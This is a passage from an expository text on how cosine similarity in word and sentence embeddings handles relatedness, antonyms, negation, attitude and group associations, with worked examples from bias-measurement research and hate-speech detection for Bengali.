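Two names can have a high cosine and still be easy to tell apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose we count how often each name occurs near "community", "family", "temple" and "mosque", and get (50, 30, 20, 2) for "Hindu" and (50, 30, 2, 20) for "Muslim". The cosine is 3480/3804, or 0.91, because both names have the same large counts for "community" and "family". Subtracting the "mosque" count from the "temple" count still separates them, since it gives 18 for "Hindu" and −18 for "Muslim".

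Words for opposite acts also share contexts. People attack and defend the same shops and temples, and news reports of both mention the same police officers and crowds. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which are identical except for the last word. An encoder that learned Bengali well should therefore put "attack" fairly close to "defend", and "Hindu" fairly close to "Muslim".

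### Similar or merely related

Words can also be close because they refer to things found in the same situations. Hill and colleagues distinguish similarity, as between "car" and "bike", from association or relatedness, as between "car" and "petrol". Cars and bikes both have wheels and carry people. Petrol has neither property, but it occurs with cars in the world and in text.

SimLex-999 was designed to measure similarity alone. Five hundred people rated its 999 word pairs, with about 50 people rating each pair. The raters were told that related things are not necessarily similar. Most of the pairs came from an earlier experiment in which people named the first word that a given word brought to mind. That experiment also provided a separate measure of association.

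| Pair | Association rank (of 999) | Similarity rank (of 999) | Similarity score (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 12 | 12 | 9.40 |
| attention, awareness | 895 | 58 | 8.73 |
| leave, enter | 89 | 841 | 1.38 |
| smart, dumb | 92 | 947 | 0.60 |

Opposites score low here because of the instructions given to raters. WordSim-353, an older collection, told its raters to treat opposites as similar because they belong to the same domain. Whether a high cosine for "attack" and "defend" counts as an error therefore depends on which notion of similarity the researcher is using.

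Both older and recent embeddings capture relatedness better than similarity. The models that Hill and colleagues tested had rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.41 with the SimLex-999 similarity ratings. *One Word Is Not Enough* (Ranjan, 2025) tested seven recent embedding models, trying several ways of presenting each word and keeping the best. All seven did better on MEN, a collection of relatedness ratings, than on SimLex-999. The highest score on SimLex-999 was 0.69, compared with 0.86 on MEN. The gap was wider for older static embeddings, which scored 0.37 to 0.48 on SimLex-999 and 0.74 to 0.81 on MEN.

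Models are scored against the average of many raters, which is less noisy than any one person's ratings. A score of 0.69 therefore does not by itself show human-level performance, even though two SimLex-999 raters agree with each other at 0.67 on average. On WordSim-353, for example, raters agreed with each other at 0.61 but with the average of the other raters at 0.76.

The use of cosine may explain some of the remaining shortfall. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested concept vectors from a large language model on SimLex-999 and reported a score of 0.705 with cosine and 0.771 when comparing the same vectors by rank.

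The Bengali probe mixes similarity and relatedness. "Human" and "Muslim" both name people, while "human" and "religion" are related but name very different things. In all three encoders, "human" has a higher cosine with "religion" than with "Muslim" (0.970 against 0.883 in BanglaBERT). This is consistent with the cosines reflecting relatedness more than similarity, but without a baseline the difference could have other causes.

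The relation between "human" and "Muslim" is also one-way, since every Muslim is human but not every human is Muslim. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, point out that a symmetric measure such as cosine cannot express this, because its value is the same in either order. Some closeness between a general word and a more specific one is reasonable, and it doesn't imply that an encoder would treat either as a substitute for the other.

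Names of religions all belong to one category, and BERT's cosines are a poor guide to similarity within a category. *Comparing in context* (Apallius de Vos, van den Boogerd and colleagues, 2022) compared the cosines with people's ratings of how similar two birds, two professions or two sports are. The correlations were 0.10 for birds, 0.19 for professions and 0.18 for sports. The researchers then trained a matrix of weights, B, and took the cosine of Bu and Bv instead of u and v. On pairs left out of the training, the correlations rose to 0.31, 0.50 and 0.45. BERT's vectors had not changed, so they already contained information about similarity that the ordinary cosine did not capture. The same words probably occurred in both the training and the test pairs, which would inflate the new correlations, and rogue dimensions may explain part of the original failure. Even so, a slightly higher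 cosine for "Muslim" and "Hindu" than for "Muslim" and "Christian" is weak evidence about which religions BERT treats as most alike.

### Opposites and negated statements

Cosine similarity does not reliably distinguish antonyms from synonyms, even in newer models. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, compared thousands of English synonym and antonym pairs in static embeddings, BERT's input table and two OpenAI embedding models. Cosine similarity had much the same distribution for antonym pairs as for synonym pairs.

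The vectors still contained the distinction. Luisto subtracted one word's vector from the other's and trained a small neural network to classify the result. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The network was right about 70% of the time for BERT and 85% for the larger OpenAI model, while a linear classifier did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the order of the words in a pair is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the difference vector, so a straight boundary that puts "hot minus cold" on one side tends to put "cold minus hot" on the other.

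Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs of each of five types from WordNet, a database of English words: synonyms, antonyms, two kinds of category relation and random pairs. They put both words of a pair into a short sentence before extracting a vector, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's vectors, to tell the types apart. The probe's best accuracy on antonyms was 0.68 in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 0.73 in GPT-2 and 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B. Average cosines, however, were nearly the same for synonyms and antonyms in most of the layers they examined.

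This contrast is less clear than it looks. Diera and Scherp gave the probe sentences but measured the cosines without them. They also did not report correcting the cosines for anisotropy, which alone could push all the averages towards 1. Many WordNet opposites differ only by a prefix such as "un-", so the probe may have learned partly from spelling. Luisto's result, which depends on neither sentences nor average cosines, supports the same conclusion.

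Raising the threshold for "similar" doesn't reliably keep opposites apart. When Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) grouped Turkish synonyms in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, opposites often ended up in the same group even with stricter thresholds. They trained a classifier on 843,000 labelled pairs to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.90.

For whole statements, the number of shared words matters a great deal. Replacing "burn" with "protect" in "We will burn the Hindu shops on Friday" reverses the meaning, but the two sentences still share seven of their nine different words, an overlap of 0.78. "Our group is setting fire to Hindu businesses at week's end" keeps the threat but shares only "Hindu" with the original, an overlap of 0.06. An encoder whose cosine mostly follows wording will rate the reversed sentence as closer to the original.

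Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether cosine similarity separates paraphrases from reversals, which have the opposite meaning to the original, using nine encoder set-ups and two tasks. The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a paraphrase has a higher cosine with the original than a reversal does, so guessing would give 0.5. When the reversals shared most of their words with the original and the paraphrases shared few, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of set-up and task, meaning that every reversal had a higher cosine than every paraphrase.

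When Frias balanced the word overlap, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. For complete reversals and paraphrases with the same high overlap, the two best encoders scored between 0.79 and 0.90. So the better encoders respond to meaning, but wording can outweigh it. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, so the results for any one encoder are very uncertain. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) also found that embedding models differ, and that some cannot separate a negated sentence from one with a harmless change.

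Ordinary text does not balance word overlap, and Frias gives a practical example. A program in use approved a rewritten instruction if its cosine with the original was at least 0.60. It approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96. The equivalent error in detecting incitement would be to treat a call to protect a neighbourhood as a copy of a known threat against it.

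A small change in angle can still be systematic. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied a model that matches text with images and found that adding "not" to a phrase moved its vector by 31% of the vector's length. If the lengths before and after are equal, the cosine between "X" and "not X" is 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. But the average cosine between the shifts for different phrases was 0.62, so "not" moved the vectors in a fairly consistent direction that another program could in principle use.

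Further training can make cosine more sensitive to negation. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, started with MPNet, an encoder trained for sentence similarity. MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". They trained it to place sentences closer to versions hedged with words such as "probably" and farther from negated versions. The first cosine fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

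MPNet's score rose from 8.1% to 40.6% on a test of matching questions to documents that differ in a negation, where guessing gives 25%. As it improved on this test, its average score on general document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Embeddings are useful for search largely because they place texts on the same topic close together, including texts that disagree.

### What a word refers to and the attitude it carries

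When a writer calls a Hindu neighbour an "infidel", "Hindu" and "infidel" refer to the same person, but only "infidel" is an insult. In 1892, the philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from how it presents that thing. Attitude is part of how an expression presents a person, and a hate speech detector needs to recognise that attitude separately from the person's group.

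Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, studied pairs of American political phrases that refer to the same thing but differ in partisan tone. They trained word2vec on speeches in Congress from 1981 to 2011 and on articles from 383 news outlets, treating each phrase as a single word. "Undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 in a smaller set of speeches, 0.95 in a larger one and 0.96 in the news articles. "Estate tax" and "death tax" scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

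The team then tried to split each vector in two. They trained one network to keep information about what a phrase refers to while preventing a classifier from guessing the speaker's party, and another to do the reverse. They also required that the two parts together could reconstruct the original vector. For the smaller set of speeches, they used either the bill or the policy topic under debate as the label for reference. The larger collections had no such label, so the team used word2vec's task of predicting nearby words instead.

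The table gives the cosine of "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" before and after the split.

| Text and label for reference | Original vectors | Reference part | Attitude part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, by bill | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Speeches, by topic | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| More speeches, nearby words | 0.95 | 0.98 | −0.33 |
| News, nearby words | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

In the larger set of speeches, the split worked as intended: the two phrases became almost identical in reference but pointed in partly opposite directions in attitude. Their original cosine of 0.95 did not reflect this large difference. In the version that used policy topics, the same two phrases instead moved apart in reference and closer together in attitude. Across all the phrase pairs, attitude moved further apart in 13 of 13 pairs in the larger set of speeches and 10 of 11 in the news, but in only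 3 of 5 in each of the other versions.

A shared attitude can also make phrases closer. In the news embeddings, 66% of the ten nearest neighbours of strongly partisan words shared the word's political leaning, compared with 40% in the reference part. Two phrases may therefore have a high cosine because the same side uses both, even if they concern different policies. Webson and colleagues used party as a crude stand-in for attitude. They also did not report the cosines of random pairs, so 0.96 may be less unusual in their news embeddings than it seems.

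Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, measured the attitude a word carries by looking at its neighbours instead of splitting its vector. They trained word2vec embeddings for each year of the New York Times from 1986 to 2015 and compared "gay" with "homosexual". For each label, they found the 500 words with the highest cosine similarity to it and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words were, from 0 to 1.

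"Gay" and "homosexual" can refer to the same people, but in the newspaper the neighbours of "homosexual" were less pleasant than those of "gay" over the period as a whole (p < 0.0001). The gap widened over time, as the average pleasantness rose for "gay" and fell slightly for "homosexual". In 2015, the nearest neighbours of "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those of "homosexual" included "adultery", "pedophilia" and "abhorrent".

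The newspaper's rules probably explain part of the change. By 2013 the New York Times had restricted "homosexual" to quotations, paraphrases and references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, which would leave it among harsher words even if reporters' attitudes had not changed. The word had also become rare, appearing in 208 of the paragraphs the team analysed from 2014, compared with 3,669 for "gay".

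A group's name can be close to negative words even when the writers are not hostile to the group. As Mendelsohn and colleagues note, "A violently attacked B" is a very negative sentence, but its writer may sympathise with B. They found that the words closest to "gay" were unusually negative in 1999, which they connect to extensive reporting on the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student. An encoder trained on sympathetic news reports could likewise place the name of a religious minority that is often attacked close to words for violence.

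### "Us" and "them" depend on the speaker

Whether a name marks an in-group or an out-group depends on the speaker, so this is harder to find in a vector than reference or attitude. A static embedding of "Muslim" is the same whether the writer is a Muslim or a Hindu nationalist.

At best, that vector averages the different ways a word is used. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents how people write about their own group, and (0, 1) represents how they write about outsiders. If half the uses of "Muslim" in the training text are of each kind, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with both directions. These cosines reflect the mix of writers in the training text and can't be used to identify who is "us" in a particular comment.

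Researchers can train separate word vectors for different groups of speakers. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Biased Terms in News Articles*, did so for the left-wing HuffPost and the right-wing Breitbart, then aligned the two sets to compare each word's vectors across the outlets. They expected biased words to differ more between the outlets than other words, but found no such pattern. The median cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.60 for the biased words and 0.56 for the whole shared vocabulary.

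"Immigrants", "border" and "welfare" were among the exceptions, with noticeably different neighbours in the two outlets. The Breitbart vectors did rather badly on standard tests, so the comparison may have missed some differences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that political opponents use every loaded word differently. Both outlets also write for Americans, and most writers at either may use a name such as "immigrants" for outsiders.

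Differences can appear even among people on the same side. *Context-Specific Embeddings of Extremism*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, analysed 1,961,836 messages by 7,530 users of white supremacist servers on Discord, a chat platform. It used records of offline activism to identify 778 people as activists, and a regression to estimate how a term's vector shifts with the type of speaker and the date.

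Activists used the movement's key terms when talking about mobilisation and action, while other members used them as bystanders and commentators. The difference was greatest in the run-up to major events such as the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville. Both groups presumably agreed about who belonged to their in-group, so a shift in a word's vector between groups of speakers does not by itself mean that the in-group and out-group have switched. The activists also used fewer slurs and less openly violent language than other members, so a detector that relies on such words would be less likely to flag them.

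Another approach gives the speakers vectors too. de Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, studied the vocabulary of anti-women communities on Reddit, using more than four million posts and comments. The method learns vectors for 33,880 users and 44,679 words from how much more often each user writes a word than one would expect. A word's relevance to a group in a given month is

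r = ū·w

where w is the word's vector for that month and ū is the average vector of the group's users. The same word can therefore have a high score for one group and a low score for another, which a cosine between two words cannot show.

De Kock tested how well such scores pick out the communities' own terms from 1,803 words, about half of which were genuine. The best version had an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.52 for a random ordering. Ranking words by their word2vec cosine similarity to known terms did hardly better than chance, at 0.56. The test may somewhat favour the new method, since that method or its best competitor had ranked many of the words highly.

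High relevance shows that a group uses a word, but the word may well refer to people outside the group. Incels, men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, use "foid" as a derogatory term for a woman, so the word is part of their in-group language but refers to an out-group. A detector would need both facts and a way to catch dogwhistles, ordinary words that a community gives a special meaning outsiders miss.

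Contextual embeddings can distinguish in-group from out-group uses of a term better than static ones when the text reveals the speaker's side. In "We Muslims must protect our shops" and "Those Muslims must leave our town", the encoder's layers can add information from "we" or "those" to the vector for "Muslims". A particular encoder may or may not do this.

Some comments contain no clue to the writer's intent. "The Muslims are coming on Friday" could be a warning, a welcome or an invitation to an ambush, depending on who posts it and where. An encoder given only those six words produces the same vectors in all three cases. To separate them, a developer would have to add context, such as the post the comment replies to or the writer's earlier messages.

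## Measuring whether a group's name lies closer to violence words

An encoder may have learned from its training text to place one group's name closer to words for violence than another group's name. A single cosine can't show this, so association tests measure whether one set of words is closer than another to a set of attribute words, such as words for violence.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

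The best-known association test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016). *Science* published the final version as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). WEAT adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment that times people as they sort words. People sort faster when they label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time.

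The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, for the two groups, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a target word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Let A be "kill" and "burn", and B be "help" and "build". The cosines in this table are invented.

| | kill | burn | help | build | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
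| Hindu | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Both names are slightly closer to the violence words than to "help" and "build", and this difference is 0.02 larger for "Muslim" than for "Hindu". Half of that 0.02 comes from "Muslim" being closer to the violence words, and half from its being farther from "help" and "build". A researcher should report the average similarity to each set of words separately, since the same gap could come entirely from the second set.

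Subtraction removes whatever all the cosines have in common. In the idealised encoder described earlier, where all words share a component m, the difference between two cosines is

(c₁ − c₂) / (|m|² + 1)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the cosines of the word-specific parts. Subtraction removes the high baseline, but the result is smaller than c₁ − c₂. If m has length 4, the divisor is 17, so a gap of 0.02 between the full cosines corresponds to a gap of 0.34 between c₁ and c₂.

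The test's effect size makes up for this shrinkage by dividing by the standard deviation of s over all the target words:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y

The shrinkage cancels because it affects the numerator and denominator of d equally. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, and the maximum is 2. With one name per group, the standard deviation is half the gap between the two names' scores, so d is always 2 or −2 unless the names tie. The test therefore needs several words for each group.

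For example, suppose the scores are 0.03 for "Muslim", 0.04 for "mosque", 0.05 for "imam" and 0.06 for "Islam", against 0.01 for "Hindu", 0.00 for "Hinduism", −0.01 for "temple" and 0.02 for "pandit". The averages are 0.045 and 0.005, the standard deviation is 0.023, and d is 1.75. The gap between the averages is only 0.04 in cosine, but the effect is large because that gap is wide compared with the spread of the scores.

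A permutation test checks whether such a gap could easily arise by chance. The test takes the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y, here 0.16, and p is the share of all equal divisions of the eight words that give a larger value. None of the 70 divisions does, so p is 0, or 1/70 (0.014) if the researcher also counts the real division. With three words per group there are only 20 divisions, so p can't fall below 0.05 if the real one is counted. A large effect size therefore does not guarantee a significant result, as Kurita and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*.

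### What the original test found

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of static embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Musical instruments were closer to pleasant words than weapons were (1.53), and typically white American first names were closer than typically Black ones (1.41). The researchers dropped some of the Black names because they were too rare in the training text, so the two groups of names probably also differed in frequency, which can distort cosines by itself.

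These effect sizes cannot be compared with those from the psychological test, where flowers and insects gave 1.35 with 32 participants, because the "subjects" of WEAT are words, not people, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues stress. A low p-value means that the pattern is consistent across the chosen words, and does not show how widely people share the association.

The result for names is also not specific to violence. The unpleasant words include "murder", "assault" and "kill", but also "vomit", "divorce" and "poverty", so a group's name could lie closer to them because writers connect it with hardship. To test for violence in particular, a researcher could use equally unpleasant but nonviolent words, such as "poverty" and "disease", as the second attribute set.

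### When the word lists change

Two follow-ups replaced the short attribute lists with much larger ones. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) again found white names closer to positive words than Black names, but no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, found a bias against typically Black names in most of the embeddings he tested, but his gender results were often the opposite of those usually reported. The racial result in static embeddings is therefore fairly robust to the choice of words. A result about religion and violence would need a similar check before anyone relied on it.

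Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, cite several studies in which changing the word lists considerably altered the results of earlier measures. Their own measure averages the vectors in each list before computing a cosine. When they randomly cut each group's list to three or five words, the new scores for embeddings had rank correlations of at least 0.88 with the originals. This is reassuring, but shortening a list at random is a milder change than replacing it with one that another researcher wrote from scratch.

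WEAT compares only two groups, but Bommasani and Liang's measure can compare more. It divides each group's association with a concept by the total over all groups, then adds up the absolute differences between these shares and a reference. The reference, which has to be explicit, could be equal association for every group, a real-world statistic or the associations in the model's training text. The same encoder could be biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another.

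Dividing by the total makes the score depend on the baseline cosine. If three religions have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with violence, their shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the score against an equal reference is 0.33. Adding 0.7 to every cosine leaves the gaps between them unchanged but cuts the score to 0.07. An encoder with high anisotropy could therefore look much fairer than it is.

### From single words to many contexts

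May and colleagues extended WEAT to contextual encoders in 2019 with the Sentence Encoder Association Test. It puts each word into a bland sentence, such as "This is a mosque", and compares the sentence vectors. Their results were mixed, and they doubted that the test's assumptions hold in general because it was sensitive to details.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, ran 92 association tests on several models. Of the 21 tests about combined identities, such as race and gender together, 10% to 71% showed a significant effect in the expected direction, depending on the model.

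A bland template gives only one of the contexts in which people use a group's name. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates and introduced the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). For each trial, CEAT picks a random real sentence for every word and computes d from the words' vectors in those sentences. Many trials give a whole distribution of effect sizes. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes how CEAT combines them into a weighted average:

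CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect size in trial i. The weight vᵢ is 1 divided by the sum of two variances, one within the trial and one between trials. The p-value is

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(|CES| / SE))

where SE is the standard error of the average and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Guo and Caliskan found evidence of every bias they tested, but the size of each bias varied with the context. This variation is useful to know because a name that is close to violence words in half its contexts and far from them in the rest can have an average near zero.

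The p-value is less useful, because running more trials can make almost any effect significant. If each trial's total variance is 0.36, then 10,000 trials give a standard error of 0.006, and a negligible combined effect of 0.02 has a p-value below 0.001. All the trials use the same target words, so running more trials doesn't show that the result would hold for other words. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), which took 10,000 random Reddit sentences for each word, reports only one test that detected gender bias in pretrained RoBERTa, with a combined effect of about 0.5.

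Bommasani and Liang call it a "type error" to give a contextual encoder any single score, because BERT's vectors for the same words will have different associations in the *New York Times* and in a misogynistic forum. On this view, a developer of a Bengali detector should measure associations in the kind of comments the detector will process.

### Correcting the scores for anisotropy

Subtracting cosines cancels a component that is identical in every vector, but not a rogue dimension that varies from word to word. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested how much this matters by running ten standard WEAT tests on seven models, before and after a correction called whitening:

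z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's vector, μ is the average vector of a large sample, and Σ is a table of how the coordinates vary together. Unlike standardizing, whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. Some changed sign, as the table of selected effect sizes shows.

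| Test | Model | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments and weapons, pleasant and unpleasant | GPT-2 | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| Maths and arts, male and female | GPT-2 | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | GPT-2 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | GloVe | 0.95 | 0.24 |

In GPT-2's embeddings before whitening, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were. The result after whitening is more believable, both because it matches common sense and because whitening raised the rank correlation between GPT-2's cosines and the SimLex-999 similarity ratings from 0.097 to 0.411.

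The results on race are harder to interpret. They make up eight of the 12 results that lost significance, and BERT lost all three of its race results. Anisotropy may have exaggerated these associations, or whitening may have shrunk a real difference in how people write about the two groups, because it shrinks the directions in which words vary most. Ono and colleagues do not determine the cause.

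A high baseline cosine did not reliably predict which models would be affected. RoBERTa, with a baseline of 0.954, had one changed result out of ten, while word2vec, with a baseline of 0.059, had three. Researchers who measure a group's association with violence should therefore report the score with and without a correction, even for a model with a low baseline.

### Islam and terrorism in the news

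Association tests can also follow how writers' use of a group's name changes. Stanford News (2018) reported on a project by Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues that treated embeddings as a "historical lens" on stereotypes. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), they trained separate static embeddings on successive periods of the *New York Times* from the late 1980s to the mid-2000s. They then compared how close words about Islam and words about Christianity lay to words about terrorism. Their main measure uses the distance between vectors instead of the angle:

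Σ (|v − g₁| − |v − g₂|)

The sum runs over the vectors v of the terrorism words, and g₁ and g₂ are the average vectors for the two religions. A lower sum means the first religion is relatively closer to the terrorism words. Islam's association with terrorism, relative to Christianity's, rose around the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993 and again around the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The choice between distance and angle can change the result. Bommasani and Liang compared both versions with American employment figures for men and women in each decade of the 20th century. The angle version had a rank correlation of 0.758 with those figures, and the distance version 0.127. Their comparison concerned gender and jobs, but it is a reason to check that a trend in religion and terrorism appears with both versions.

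The timing suggests that the embeddings reflect what the newspaper was reporting, not necessarily hostility to Muslims. In vectors that Mendelsohn and colleagues trained on the same newspaper, the ten words nearest to LGBTQ terms in 2000 included "homophobia" and "discrimination", which both name hostility that LGBTQ people suffer.

An association can also accurately reflect a fact. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly GloVe associated each of 50 occupations with women and the share of American workers in that occupation who were women.

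The source of an association can affect a detector's accuracy. If "Hindu" is close to "burn" because Bengali newspapers report attacks on Hindu homes, a classifier that treats the name as a warning sign could flag the victims' appeals for help.

### Contrast axes

Words for opposite acts, such as "attack" and "defend", tend to have similar vectors, so a group's name may be close to both. A contrast axis isolates the direction in which the two differ. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, define it as

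V = average of the vectors in L − average of the vectors in R

where L and R are sets of adjectives with opposite meanings. The cosine between a word's vector and V is positive if the word lies towards L and negative if it lies towards R.

If "attack" is (4, 1) and "defend" is (4, −1), their cosine is 0.88 because they share a large first coordinate. That coordinate cancels when "defend" is subtracted from "attack", which leaves V as (0, 2). A word with the vector (4, 0.5) then has a positive cosine with V, which places it on the side of "attack", while (4, −0.5) has a negative cosine and falls on the side of "defend".

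This measure is closely related to WEAT. When all the vectors have length 1, the cosine with the axis is s(w)/|V|, so it ranks words in the same order as s(w). When the two sets lie close together, dividing by |V| magnifies both the scores and any noise in them.

In a contextual encoder, antonyms may have similar vectors because the sentences they come from suit either word. "The ___ crowd gathered at the temple" could contain "violent" or "peaceful", but "violent" is the likelier word in "The ___ crowd set fire to the temple". Lucy and colleagues took up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, blanked out the adjective and had BERT predict it. They discarded sentences where BERT gave the adjective's antonyms a higher average probability than its synonyms, and used the 100 that most favoured the synonyms.

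Each axis was tested by leaving out one adjective at a time, rebuilding the axis from the rest and checking whether the missing adjective fell on the correct side. An axis counted as consistent if the average score was not on the wrong side for either set of adjectives. Of the 723 candidate axes, the following numbers passed.

| Vectors | Consistent axes |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 393 |
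| BERT, selected sentences | 436 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardized | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardized | 512 |

Standardizing the vectors helped more than selecting sentences, but only the two together outperformed the much older GloVe. Even with both, 211 axes failed. BERT had trouble separating "lower-class" from "upper-class", for example, so an axis from violent to peaceful would need to be checked separately.

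An axis may also measure something broader than its labels suggest. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues that placed 20 social categories, including Muslims and Christians, on axes for warmth and competence. Groups that scored high on one tended to score high on the other, although a leading theory of stereotypes predicts that the two should be unrelated or opposed. Both axes may partly measure how favourably people write about a group, and an axis from "violent" to "peaceful" could do the same.

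### How men's extremist communities write about women

Lucy and colleagues applied their axes to the manosphere, a collection of mostly male online communities with extreme views about gender and relationships. Their data contained more than two billion tokens from Reddit and seven other forums, from 2005 to 2019. Words for women that became popular in later waves of the movement, including the incel wave, were closer to "detestable" and "dirty" than words from earlier waves were.

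That result could come from the words themselves, since slurs have hostile associations wherever they occur. To measure the surrounding text separately, the researchers replaced every word for women with "person" or "people" and computed new vectors. The contexts were still more "detestable", "sickening" and "dirty" than those in mainstream relationship forums, and the difference peaked between late 2017 and mid-2019. After the same replacement, the contexts of "foids" and "femoids" were also more dehumanizing than those of "women".

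A researcher could replace "Muslims" and "Hindus" with "people" in real comments and compare the contexts on an axis from violent to peaceful. Any difference would come from the comments, not from what the encoder had already learned about the names. But the replacement word has its own associations. When Lucy and colleagues replaced occupations with "person", that word dominated the results, and they had to look for small shifts from its usual position.

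Even this method cannot separate hostility from sympathy, which is why Lucy and colleagues call embedding distances a "foggy window". They suggest reading the sentences at the extremes of an axis, or using grammar to find the verbs and adjectives that apply directly to a group, though such words can be scarce.

### Finding coded antisemitic terms

Closeness to known terms can also help people find new ones. Some writers use ordinary words such as "globalist" as code for Jews, and a detector trained on slurs may miss these words. *Coded Term Discovery for Online Hate Speech Detection* (Kikkisetti, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that suggests such terms for people to check.

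The study started with 659 posts from lightly moderated platforms, collected by searching for known antisemitic expressions such as "New World Order". A program listed frequent two- and three-word phrases in the posts, then removed the known expressions and any phrase containing an explicitly Jewish term, leaving 94 candidate phrases.

The team expanded BERT's vocabulary from 30,000 to 55,000 entries so that it would no longer split many of the words in such posts, and trained it to predict missing words in 56,000 further posts. Many of the new vectors must have been learned from very few examples, since 56,000 posts is a small number for 25,000 new entries.

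The program then computed each candidate's average cosine with 14 known terms, using vectors that included some of the surrounding words. It counted a candidate as suspicious if its average was above the median for all candidates. It repeated this with ten different amounts of surrounding text and labelled candidates antisemitic if they were suspicious at least nine times.

The best version had an accuracy of 0.80, a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.83. Since 29 of the 94 candidates were antisemitic, it must have found about 24 of them, missed five and wrongly flagged 14 others. Labelling every candidate harmless would have given an accuracy of 0.69. The correctly flagged terms included "white genocide" and "FEMA camps", both references to conspiracy theories, while the wrongly flagged ones included "big part" and "New York City".

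Those errors make sense because every post came from a search for antisemitic expressions, so even an ordinary phrase like "big part" appeared in hostile contexts. A high cosine showed that a phrase tended to appear in such contexts, but not that it was code for anything.

A list of coded terms may improve a detector, but the evidence here is doubtful. Kikkisetti and colleagues tested three classifiers on 132 posts. They report a precision of 0.90 for one that used whole posts, 0.73 for one that used coded terms, and 0.92 for a combination that flagged a post if either of the others did. The combination would therefore repeat every false alarm from both. The reported figures imply that the coded-term classifier alone raised about 34 false alarms, so the combined precision could not have exceeded about 0.74 on the same posts.

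The median threshold would also be a problem in regular use because it marks about half the candidates as suspicious at each step, even if none is antisemitic. Repeating the step with more or less surrounding text does little to prevent this, because the same phrases are likely to score high each time. A threshold based on the cosines of phrases from ordinary posts would let the program return an empty list.

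## Whether high similarity explains a classifier's mistakes

Khondoker and colleagues argue that their classifier confuses Religio-communal and Noncommunal comments because BanglaBERT places words such as "Muslim" and "human" close together. Even if these cosines were unusually high compared with a random-pair baseline, they would explain the confusion only if the classifier could not use the remaining difference between the vectors.

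### Telling apart vectors with a high cosine

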